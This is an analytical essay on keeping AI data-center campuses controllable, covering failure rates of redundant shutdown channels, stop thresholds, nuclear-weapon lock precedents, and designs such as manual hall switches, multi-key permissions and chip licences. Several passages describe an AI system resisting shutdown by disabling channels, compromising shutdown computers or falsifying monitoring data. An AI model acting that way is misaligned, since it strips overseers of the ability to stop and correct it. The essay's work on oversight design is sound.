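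More frequent tests reduce both kinds of hidden failure. Testing four times a year would cut the two-of-three figure from 0.13% to about 0.03%. Using two different kinds of channel also helps, even when one is much less reliable. If either channel can act alone, they share no causes of failure, and one has ten times the hidden-failure rate of the other, the formula for unequal channels, λ₁λ₂T²/3, gives 0.13%. That is almost the same as the figure for two good channels that share 10% of their failures. This is the best engineering argument for an outside switch, though the switch would add its own false trips, including any from misuse by the people who controlled it.

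### Attackers and capable AI systems

An attacker looks for what the channels share. In 2017, malware called Triton, also known as Trisis, infected the safety controllers at a refinery. According to *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an analysis by the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, the controllers had three processors that ran the same logic and voted on the result. This two-of-three design protects against random faults, but an intruder who can change the shared logic doesn't have to compromise each processor separately.

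US prosecutors allege that the attackers wanted the ability to damage the refinery and injure people nearby. Instead, the malware caused a fault, and the safety equipment automatically shut the refinery down twice, according to the Justice Department's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*. The security firm FireEye, quoted in ITPro's *TRITON malware threatens industrial machinery with physical damage*, found that a check between the redundant processors had failed, and judged with moderate confidence that the attackers had caused the shutdown by accident. The same intrusion could therefore have caused failed shutdowns, and it did cause unwanted ones. The case also supports designs that shut down when their parts disagree, though an attacker could then shut down an AI campus by causing such a disagreement.

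The formulas also assume that emergencies arrive at random times. An attacker who knew the test schedule could strike just before a test, when hidden failures are most likely to have built up. The chance of a failed shutdown would then be 2% instead of 1% for one channel, and 0.12%, three times the average, for two-of-three without shared failures.

A capable AI system that resists shutdown would break the assumption more thoroughly, because the emergency itself would cause the channels to fail. If such a system could disable every channel in 5% of emergencies, the chance of a failed shutdown would be at least 5% however good the equipment was, and the 0.13% in the table would hardly matter. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists systems acting to prevent their own shutdown as one of the difficulties for off-switches. It also describes checking that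 emergency mechanisms can withstand exploitation by increasingly capable AI as a significant challenge. Annual tests can detect a jammed breaker but not how a system would interfere with the breaker in a real emergency. The probability of deliberate interference can't be estimated from maintenance records either, so a precise failure rate for a campus shutdown system would be misleading if it left that out.

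### When the danger justifies stopping

Even when the shutdown equipment works, somebody has to decide when to use it. A simple rule is to stop the system when p × C > S, where p is the probability that it will cause a catastrophe if it keeps running, C is the cost of the catastrophe, and S is the cost of stopping. The threshold for p is therefore S/C. The figures that follow are invented to illustrate the rule.

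Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and an emergency stop would shut down the 100 MW campus for a week. The campus's chips cost $2.4 billion, or roughly $12 million a week over four years, and restarting would bring the cost of the stop to perhaps $20 million. Now suppose hospitals depend on the campus and a sudden week-long outage would cause 100 deaths, valued at $10 million each. Or suppose defense systems depend on it and the outage would raise the chance of a $5 trillion war by one percentage point.

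| What depends on the campus | Cost of stopping | Stop if the probability of catastrophe exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the developer's training run | $20 million | 0.002% (1 in 50,000) |
| Hospitals | About $1 billion | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |
| Defense systems | $50 billion | 5% (1 in 20) |

Officials should tolerate 2,500 times as much risk before shutting down the defense campus as before shutting down the training campus. This complicates the case for continuity of compute, because vital services' dependence on a campus is both the main reason to give it secure power and the reason shutting it down is hard to justify.

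Suppose a dangerous loss of control begins in one week out of 10,000, and a monitor catches 90% of these events but also gives a false alarm in 1% of ordinary weeks. Because real events are so rare, an alarm means only about a 0.9% chance of real danger. That is above the shutdown threshold for the first two campuses but below it for the third, the defense campus. If two monitors that err independently both raise the alarm, the chance is about 45%, which justifies stopping even the defense campus. Waiting for both alarms, however, would miss 19% of real events instead of 10%. Two monitors built on the same AI model would probably share many of their mistakes, so the second alarm would add much less evidence.

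The rule also assumes that a shutdown prevents the catastrophe. If copies of the system were running elsewhere and stopping the campus would prevent the catastrophe in only one case in ten, each threshold would be ten times higher, and officials would need a 50% probability of catastrophe to justify stopping the defense campus.

People who think that AI could kill everyone will object that $1 trillion is far too low. A much larger figure pushes the threshold so close to zero that the rule requires a shutdown after every alarm. In this example, false alarms come about once every two years. A developer could tolerate that at a training campus, but at the hospital campus each shutdown would cause 100 deaths, and the operators would soon have reason to ignore or bypass the alarm. People who think the danger is remote can accept the same rule and almost never shut a campus down. The two groups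 disagree about p and C, and neither engineering data nor the rule can settle that disagreement.

Reducing the cost of stopping helps under either view. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a shutdown works only if it does not create a greater hazard, and that the shutdown plan must identify which functions have to continue by independent means. The Singapore document gives the example of a driving system, which needs another system to take over when it stops. If a backup service prevented 90 of the 100 hospital deaths, stopping would cost $120 million and the threshold would fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,000. Spare capacity at another site, which continuity advocates already recommend, would therefore make a shutdown easier to order.

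### The nuclear precedent

The US military has had to prevent both kinds of failure in nuclear weapons, where either could be catastrophic. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* sets out the requirement that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorizes it and never detonate otherwise. Insiders call this the always/never rule.

The department defines "never" as a chance of premature nuclear detonation of at most one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and at most one in a million in an accident. To meet the accident limit, designers use two switches called stronglinks, which keep electricity from the detonators until each receives its own signal. A person has to enter one signal, and the other normally comes from sensors that recognize the weapon's expected flight path. Sidney Drell, a physicist quoted in Steven Bellovin's history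 of nuclear locks on a Columbia University website, put the chance of one stronglink failing at less than one in a thousand. If the two fail independently, the chance of both failing is less than one in a million. In this both-must-agree arrangement, designers use different signal patterns for the two switches so that one flaw is less likely to defeat both.

Stronglinks protect mainly against accidents. The military added coded locks, called permissive action links, to stop people from using a weapon without permission. Bellovin traces the locks to concern about US weapons in Europe, where inspectors found armed German and Turkish aircraft ready for takeoff, and the only visible control was one young American sentry. The armed forces long resisted the locks. They accepted them because commanders could then disperse weapons in a crisis, making them harder to destroy or capture, and still control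 their use.

That bargain is the closest precedent for an AI campus with secure power. Control over a weapon no longer depended on keeping it in a well-guarded place, so improving its chances of survival did not make it harder to control. Likewise, a campus could run through a blackout and remain controllable if the means of stopping it did not depend on the electricity supplier.

The history also gives reasons for caution. In 1974, when two NATO members fought each other, the defense secretary learned that many of the smaller nuclear weapons still had no coded locks. Bellovin reports that the unlock code at US missile silos was once set to eight zeros, which made the lock useless. He doesn't explain why, but commanders who feared a failed launch had an obvious motive, and a company that fears unwanted shutdowns would have a similar motive to weaken its shutdown controls. The Navy didn't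 use the locks on its submarines, partly because a submarine may be out of contact when an order comes. It relied instead on keys and procedures that involved most of the crew. The number of people who hold the codes also matters, because too many weaken control and too few could leave nobody able to send the codes after an attack.

The comparison with nuclear weapon locks fails in several ways. A weapon does nothing until someone arms it, so a lock that blocks everything by default is safe, even if it jams. An AI campus runs all the time, and people must be able to stop it on rare occasions, so a jammed shutdown control leaves it running when it should stop. An AI system might also try to defeat its own shutdown control, which a nuclear weapon cannot do. Finally, only the president can authorize the use of US nuclear weapons, while a private developer, a data-center operator and several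 officials might each claim the authority to stop a campus.

An unauthorized nuclear detonation can't be reversed, so it makes sense to require two people and two signals before a weapon can be detonated. Most unwanted shutdowns of a data center can be reversed, but the harm from failing to shut down a dangerous AI system might not be. If lawmakers required two officials to agree before stopping a training run, unwanted shutdowns would become rarer, but failed shutdowns, the more harmful mistake, would become more likely. The two-person rule fits better where defense systems depend on the campus, because the harm from an unwanted shutdown during an attack could be as hard to reverse as the harm from a failed one.

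## Designs that keep local power and leave shutdown to people

Coded locks let the US military disperse its nuclear weapons without losing control of them. Designers could similarly separate an AI campus's energy supply from its permission to compute. The developer would own the power plant and its fuel, so a blackout would not stop the campus. The chips would need permission to run, which accountable people could withdraw without help from a utility.

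At most data centers today, chips compute whenever they have electricity and the company's software gives them work. Designers could also require a separate permission at several points between the power plant and the chips. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) describe possible shutdown points in hardware, buildings, software and networks in *AI Kill Switches*, a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. At each point, a person could act narrowly or broadly, for example by disconnecting one chip or a whole data center. They also note that the person with technical control of a switch may not work for the company that developed the AI.

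Every design has to account for the campus losing contact with officials, because phone and data lines may fail along with the grid in a war or a long blackout. If the computing stops when contact ends, an attacker can shut down the campus by cutting a cable. If it continues, officials lose control of the campus when they know least about what is happening there.

### Emergency power-off buttons

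Many data centers already have buttons that cut the power to a computer room, usually placed near the room's entrances. The National Electrical Code, the model code for wiring in the United States, allows more relaxed wiring in these rooms on certain conditions. According to EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained*, one condition is a way to disconnect all the electronic equipment in the room, or in a marked zone of it, along with its dedicated cooling.

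The code's main purpose here is to protect firefighters from electrocution, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *EPO or No*. Opening the building's main breaker would not make a room safe to enter, because the UPS batteries would keep powering the racks.

Anyone standing at the door can press the button, and the power goes off almost at once. It works the same way in island mode and needs no outside communications. But it covers only one room. Suppose the 100 MW campus has 20 computing halls that draw 4 MW each, with the other 20 MW going to cooling and everything else. Staff would have to press at least 20 buttons. Pressing them would also stop the cooling while the chips were still hot, and the owner could turn everything back on an hour later.

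Data center owners have worried about unwanted shutdowns for years. TechTarget's *Data center EPO vulnerability fixed in 2011 National Electrical Code* (2010) reported that the 2011 edition let them negotiate the emergency power-off button's location with local officials to reduce the risk of accidental or malicious use. Owners who met stricter conditions could build without a button. According to EC&M, they need an approved procedure for removing power, qualified staff on hand at all times to guide emergency responders, and suitable fire protection. The exception is for equipment that has to run continuously for public safety, emergency management, national security or business continuity. An AI developer could plausibly claim it, so the campuses where continuous compute matters most may have no buttons.

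### Switching off the halls by hand

Staff could stop the computing and leave the cooling running if the two had separate breakers. Opening a switch between each UPS and the hall it feeds would cut off the racks from both the turbines and the UPS batteries. Cooling pumps, fire detection, cameras and monitoring computers would stay on other circuits. After an order to stop, technicians would go from hall to hall, open each switch and padlock it open, as electricians do before working on a circuit. If the racks had their own batteries, the chips would run for a few more minutes.

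Continued cooling protects the equipment and makes it easier to restart after a false alarm. Continued monitoring helps investigators find out what the system did.

If two technicians worked separately and each needed three minutes per hall, they could shut down the 20 halls in half an hour. Pressing the emergency buttons would be faster, but on a campus with no grid connection, stopping all the halls at once would suddenly leave the turbines producing 80 MW of unused power. The turbines might then shut down, which would also stop the cooling. Shutting down one 4 MW hall every 90 seconds gives the plant time to adjust. Half an hour is also short compared with the nearly three hours that a cluster of 100,000 chips would need to exceed the training limit in the draft halt agreement.

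Colgan and colleagues point out that an AI system might compromise the computers that would carry out a shutdown order, or might falsify its monitoring data so that nobody gives the order. Hand-operated switches remove the first weakness but don't help with the second.

If communications fail, the computing continues and the staff can still stop it, but officials can't tell them to. Standing orders would partly solve this problem. They could, for example, require staff to shut down the training halls if the site's own monitors raise an alarm and nobody outside answers within 30 minutes. The design also depends on people being able to reach the campus during a long blackout.

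The technicians work for the operator, so an owner unwilling to shut down could tell them to leave the switches alone. Officials would then need inspectors who know the switchboards and have a legal right to enter. The design uses ordinary equipment, and a campus could adopt it once it had separate breakers, a written procedure and trained staff.

### Circuits that stop the load

An electrical circuit can open the same switches in less than a second when a person or an automatic monitor sends a signal. Engineers can build it in two ways. A stop-on-command circuit leaves the switch closed until it receives a signal to open it. If the cable breaks, the switch stays closed, and nobody may notice the break until the next test. A stop-on-silence circuit needs a steady signal to keep the switch closed, so a broken cable stops the load immediately.

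Many industrial emergency circuits shut equipment down when they lose their signal, because stopping is normally the safe choice at a refinery or chemical plant. The same design suits a campus that only trains models.

Where the signal comes from matters as much as the type of circuit. Suppose it comes from a regulator's office 500 miles away, and the line drops twice a year for a few hours. A stop-on-silence circuit would cause two unwanted shutdowns a year, and an attacker could cause another by cutting the line, without touching the campus or its power plant. A timer could keep the switch closed for 24 hours after the signal ended, so that only longer outages would stop the computing. But officials who ended the signal to force a shutdown would then have to wait up to 24 hours, unless the line still worked and they could send a direct shutdown command.

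If the signal comes from a control room on the campus, an outside failure doesn't affect it. But whoever runs that room controls the computing, and at most campuses that would be the developer or its landlord. For the circuit to serve as an outside check, someone independent would have to be in the room.

These components are well established in industry, but AI companies are concentrating on software. Axios reports that they are experimenting with defenses that stop suspicious agents and shut down the resources those agents need. In September 2026 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, launched Sentry, which is meant to monitor and quarantine agents in hardware, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*. These tools can stop one agent and leave the rest of the campus running, which a switch on a 4 MW hall cannot do. But they are more exposed than such a switch to a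 system that can attack software.

### Two or more key-holders

A single person who can grant or refuse permission to run the campus might act wrongly or be out of reach. Several people could hold keys instead, at least one of them outside the company. The keys should control permission to run, because a shutdown that needed everyone's agreement would be easy to block. But if all the key-holders had to agree to let the campus run, any one of them could stop it by refusing.

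Suppose the developer, a regulator and an independent, court-appointed trustee each hold a key, and any two of them can renew the campus's permission to run. The developer can't continue without the agreement of one of the others. The regulator can't stop the campus for political reasons if the trustee disagrees. An attack that kills or isolates one key-holder doesn't stop the computing. The developer can always stop its own system without using a key.

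The trustee also makes accidental stops less likely. If each outside key-holder were unreachable 5% of the time, independently of the other, a campus that could get permission from either would lack it 0.25% of the time, compared with 5% if it relied on one. A war would probably cut off both at once, though, so at least one of them, or a deputy, should work at the campus. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps resident inspectors at US nuclear power plants. A resident key-holder could renew permission without a network during a blackout, but would need protection from pressure by the owner and should be rotated often enough to stay independent of the staff.

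Electricians use a clasp that holds several padlocks, so that nobody can restore power to a circuit until every worker has removed their lock. On a data center campus, an official could use the same clasp to lock off power to a data hall after a shutdown, preventing a restart until all the parties agreed.

Digital versions are much less mature. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes dividing the key that signs permissions among several parties, such as a regulator, elected representatives and an escrow agent. People would decide slowly whether each new generation of a model may run, and on-site equipment would enforce the decision quickly without a network. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 mechanisms, rates joint digital approval of training runs as speculative and finds no prototype. Nobody has settled who would choose the signatories or what should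 happen when one doesn't respond, and a campus couldn't rely on the design in a blackout until the second question is answered.

### Separate supplies for essential services and training

Shutting down a campus is much easier to justify when doing so doesn't cut off hospitals and defense systems. A developer could run the services they use on one electrical supply and the training of new models on another, each with its own switches.

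The electrical code has a precedent for giving special protection to part of a building. Article 708, which IEEE's *Article 708* reproduces from the 2008 edition, covers power systems for "facilities or parts of facilities" that must keep running for public safety, emergency management, national security or business continuity. But EC&M notes that the code does not require equipment that qualifies for the exception from emergency buttons to meet Article 708. An operator could therefore omit the buttons and still have one undivided power supply.

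Suppose the 100 MW campus reserves 10 MW for essential services and uses 90 MW for training. In the previous section's invented example, officials should stop a campus that served hospitals only if the chance of catastrophe exceeded about 1 in 1,000. With the hospitals on their own supply, the threshold for stopping the training halls would fall to about 1 in 50,000. The operator could also set the training side to stop by default when outside contact ended, and the essential side to continue. If the campus lost its grid connection and its gas, the diesel that could power the whole campus for two days would power the essential side alone for 20.

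The newest and most dangerous model might be the one serving the hospitals, and shutting down only the training halls would leave it running. An owner might also use the protected side for training. At 10 MW, it could hold roughly 7,600 H100 chips, enough to exceed the draft halt agreement's limit in about 36 hours. Inspectors would have to check what ran there, or the rules would have to restrict it to models that officials had already approved.

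The essential side also could not serve the hospitals if an attack cut the campus off from them, even if its chips still had power. Smaller sites near the users would often work better. The wiring follows established practice, but it does not give anyone outside the company the right to open the training switches, so it needs to be combined with one of the other designs.

### Chips that need a renewed licence

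Offline licensing would require each chip to have a cryptographic licence from an outside authority. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares the licence to a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of work. After doing that work, the chip would shut down or slow down until the operator got another licence. The authority could stop a chip by not renewing its licence, without knowing where the chip is or who supplies its electricity. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this a pause button for chips that companies have already installed.

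Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives the most detailed design. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, and each block would control some operation that the chip can't work without. A renewal takes four steps:

1. The block generates a random number, called a nonce, and the operator sends it to the authority.
2. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
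3. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance.
4. The allowance falls with every operation, and at zero the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use only about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Petrie chose a design that stops the chip when it receives no signal, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline or in an unknown place.

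A blackout that cut communications would not stop the chips immediately. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with emergency renewal by satellite or on storage devices carried to the site. This looks practical. If the campus had 76,000 chips with 1,000 blocks each, a full renewal would need 76 million signatures. At 64 bytes each, the signatures would total about 4.9 gigabytes, which would fit on a memory stick or take about 65 minutes to send over a satellite link of 10 megabits per second.

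A power failure is a bigger problem, because the allowance returns to zero whenever a chip loses power. If the campus's turbines and backup failed for a minute during a communications outage, the chips would stay off when power returned, even if their licences had days left. The earlier firmware design in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) avoids this by storing licences in permanent memory, ideally several at a time. Petrie now considers firmware faster to introduce but less secure.

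Some versions of chip licensing would not fully stop a dangerous system. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which an unlicensed chip would fall to 1% of its normal performance. The campus's 76,000 chips would then do the work of about 760, which would cripple a large training run but might be enough for an agent that needs little computing. Licences that count only operations could also let a system keep running slowly, because an allowance that lasts 7 days at full speed would last 70 days at a tenth of it. *Resourced Authority* deals with this by giving each licence an expiry date as well as a budget.

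A chip can require a licence for only some uses. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes licences for particular actions, such as very large training runs. A developer would get a licence after passing an audit, while hospitals could use the same chips without permission. If ordinary use also needed a licence, withholding it could shut down that use remotely.

Chip licences would take years to introduce. Ansari rates hardware off-switches as needing research and development, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to deploy them widely. If work had started in April 2026, when he published, chips with these controls would become common between late 2031 and 2034. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that chips already in service would stay outside the system during the transition. These include the chips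 that developers are now installing at their new campuses.

### A licence of N days and an outage of M days

A licence that lasts long enough to keep a campus running through a long outage also delays a shutdown. Suppose each licence lasts N days and the operator renews it every day while communications work. If an attack cuts communications, the chips can run for another N − 1 to N days. If the outage lasts M days and nobody can deliver new licences, the campus loses no computing when M is N − 1 or less, and stops for between M − N and M − N + 1 days when M is N or more. If officials refuse to renew a defiant owner's licence, the chips can keep running for up to N days.

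| Licence length | Computing lost in a 2-day outage | Computing lost in a 14-day outage | Longest wait after officials refuse renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 to 2 days | 13 to 14 days | 1 day |
| 7 days | None | 7 to 8 days | 7 days |
| 30 days | None | None | 30 days |

Even the one-day licence is too slow for an emergency, because a large cluster could pass the halt agreement's training limit in under three hours. A licence therefore works best as a backup to a faster control, such as a direct command or a person at the switches, in case that control fails or the owner ignores the order.

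The best licence length depends on what the campus does. Suppose, with invented figures, that a two-week outage happens once in 20 years, and that each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an emergency in which letting the licence expire is the only way to stop a dangerous system. Extending the licence from 7 days to 30 saves about a week of computing in each outage, but officials would have to wait 23 days longer in the emergency. At a training campus, where a week's stop costs $20 million, the extension saves $1 million a year. It is worth making if each day of delay in the emergency would cost less than about $435 million ($1 million ÷ (23 × 0.0001)). At a campus that supports defense systems, where a week's stop costs $50 billion, the threshold is about $1.1 trillion a day.

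If a dangerous system had a 1% chance each day of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, each day of delay in shutting it down would have an expected cost of $10 billion. In that case, the training campus should have the 7-day licence and the defense campus should have the 30-day one. A developer that had separated its supplies could use both licence lengths on the same site.

A resident key-holder would ease the trade-off by signing new licences on the campus during an outage. Licences could then be short without making the campus easy to interrupt, but the signing key would be on site, where an attacker or a defiant owner might try to get it.

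### Nvidia's objection and the replies

Nvidia opposes any built-in means of disabling its chips. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argued against them in August 2025, after a Chinese regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). In NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, he argues that such controls would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" because they create a single point of failure. Good security uses several layers so that one weakness can't bring down the whole system. The same kind of chip is used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic management, so a flaw could also cause harm outside AI laboratories.

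Reber cites the Clipper Chip, which the National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It offered strong encryption, but the government kept access to the keys. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and users lost confidence. He compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after the sale. He says features such as remotely wiping a lost phone are different because they are optional and the user controls them.

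Supporters of chip controls can answer some of these objections. Reber's warnings about secret backdoors don't apply to a published design that every buyer knows about. Petrie's main design stores no secret on the chip, only a public key for checking signatures. He would divide the signing key among several parties and use different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the harm from one theft. Requiring licences only for very large training runs would leave medical scanners unaffected.

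Licensing moves the single point of failure from the chip to the authority that signs the licences, but does not remove it. Petrie acknowledges that an attacker could permanently disable the chips by destroying every copy of the signing keys, and he recommends keeping encrypted backups in different places. Misuse by the legitimate key-holders is harder to prevent. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because many governments would not let another country hold that power over their chips. A US developer might also object to an administration it distrusted holding that power.

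Another reply is that the bill Nvidia was fighting doesn't require a kill switch. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop companies from smuggling advanced chips to China by verifying the chips' location. *The Chip Security Act*, published by the Center for AI Safety's advocacy affiliate, CAIS Action Fund, claims that the bill forbids kill switches, but the passage it quotes only bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring one. That still answers the complaint about this bill, but it doesn't answer the same complaint about Petrie's design, which is an off-switch.

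The industry has also called location tracking "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do it. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026, that customers outside the United States that rent out its chips must use software that can report the chips' location for government audits. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill, which had not yet passed. The act covers chips sent abroad, so it would not affect a campus in Texas.

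Nvidia's change of position is evidence that controls can become practical when governments press for them. It is weak evidence about off-switches, because a failed tracking system loses information, while a failed licensing system can stop a hospital's computers. Reber's objection is therefore strongest against licences for all uses of all chips and weakest against a published licence that covers only the largest training runs.

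### Drills and outside checks

None of these designs deserves trust until people have used it under realistic conditions. The commissioning process described in Article 708 is a model for the first test. Engineers test a new power system part by part and as a whole, and keep the results as a baseline for spotting deterioration later. A campus could do the same for shutdowns by recording how long each switch takes to open and how the turbines respond.

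Regular drills would then test the people as well. A useful program would include these exercises:

- An official orders a shutdown without warning, and observers time it from the order to the moment the last hall stops.
- Staff receive a forged order and have to recognize it.
- The operator cuts outside communications, and staff work from their standing orders.
- The main contact is unavailable, and a deputy has to act.
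- The halls stop while the cooling and the essential services stay on, and nobody restarts the halls until every key-holder agrees.

Drills are cheap for a training campus. Its chips cost about $12 million a week, or roughly $71,000 an hour, so four two-hour drills a year would cost about $570,000 plus the time to restart the training run. The developer could save the state of the run before most drills, but should run at least one without doing so.

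An outside observer should confirm that the computing has stopped. A meter on the supply to the halls is enough, because the reading only has to fall from 80 MW to zero. Ansari notes that power readings alone don't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and that nobody has published the rate of false alarms, but neither limitation affects this check.

A reading of zero doesn't show that the incident is over, because other services may still be carrying out an agent's earlier instructions and copies may be running at other sites. In August 2026 guidance cited in Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the machines that run their models. Feldgoise and colleagues therefore tell policymakers to settle in advance how officials will identify the source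 of an incident, choose the least disruptive measure, reach the person who controls it and verify the result.

Local fire authorities already provide an outside check. They approve the procedure and staffing of a data center that wants to build without emergency buttons, though they judge fire safety and know little about AI. Ansari rates physical inspection as ready for use, but inspectors can't be everywhere. The most demanding audit, which combines short-notice visits, hardware tests and continuous monitoring for deception, isn't yet feasible. The British amendment would have made regular exercises compulsory, but the government has rejected a similar amendment from Lord Clement-Jones, according to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*. Until a law requires drills, a developer could voluntarily invite observers to its own and publish the results without the technical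 details.

### How the designs compare

The ratings below are judgments about each design on its own. The second column covers a blackout that also cuts communications, and the third assumes the law supports the shutdown.

| Design | Keeps the campus running through a blackout | Works against an unwilling owner | Resists misuse | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency power-off button | Good | Poor, because the owner can restore power | Poor, because anyone at the door can press it | Already in use |
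| Manual switches for the halls | Good | Fair, if inspectors can enter and lock the switches | Good, because it takes time and people can see it happening | Ordinary equipment |
| Stop-on-command circuit | Good | Poor, if the owner controls the circuit | Fair, if staff can check the command | Mature in industry |
| Stop-on-silence circuit | Poor, without a timer or a signal from the site | Good, if an outsider controls the signal | Poor, because a cut line stops the campus | Mature in industry |
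| Several key-holders | Good, if one outsider works at the campus | Good, if the owner can't run without an outsider's key | Good, if no outsider can stop the campus alone | Padlocks ready; digital approval has no prototype |
| Separate supplies | Good for essential services | No effect alone, but makes an order easier to justify | Good, because essential services survive a false order | Established wiring practice |
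| Renewable chip licences | Good for up to N days, if the chips keep their power | Good, after a wait of up to N days | Depends on who holds the signing keys | Years away |
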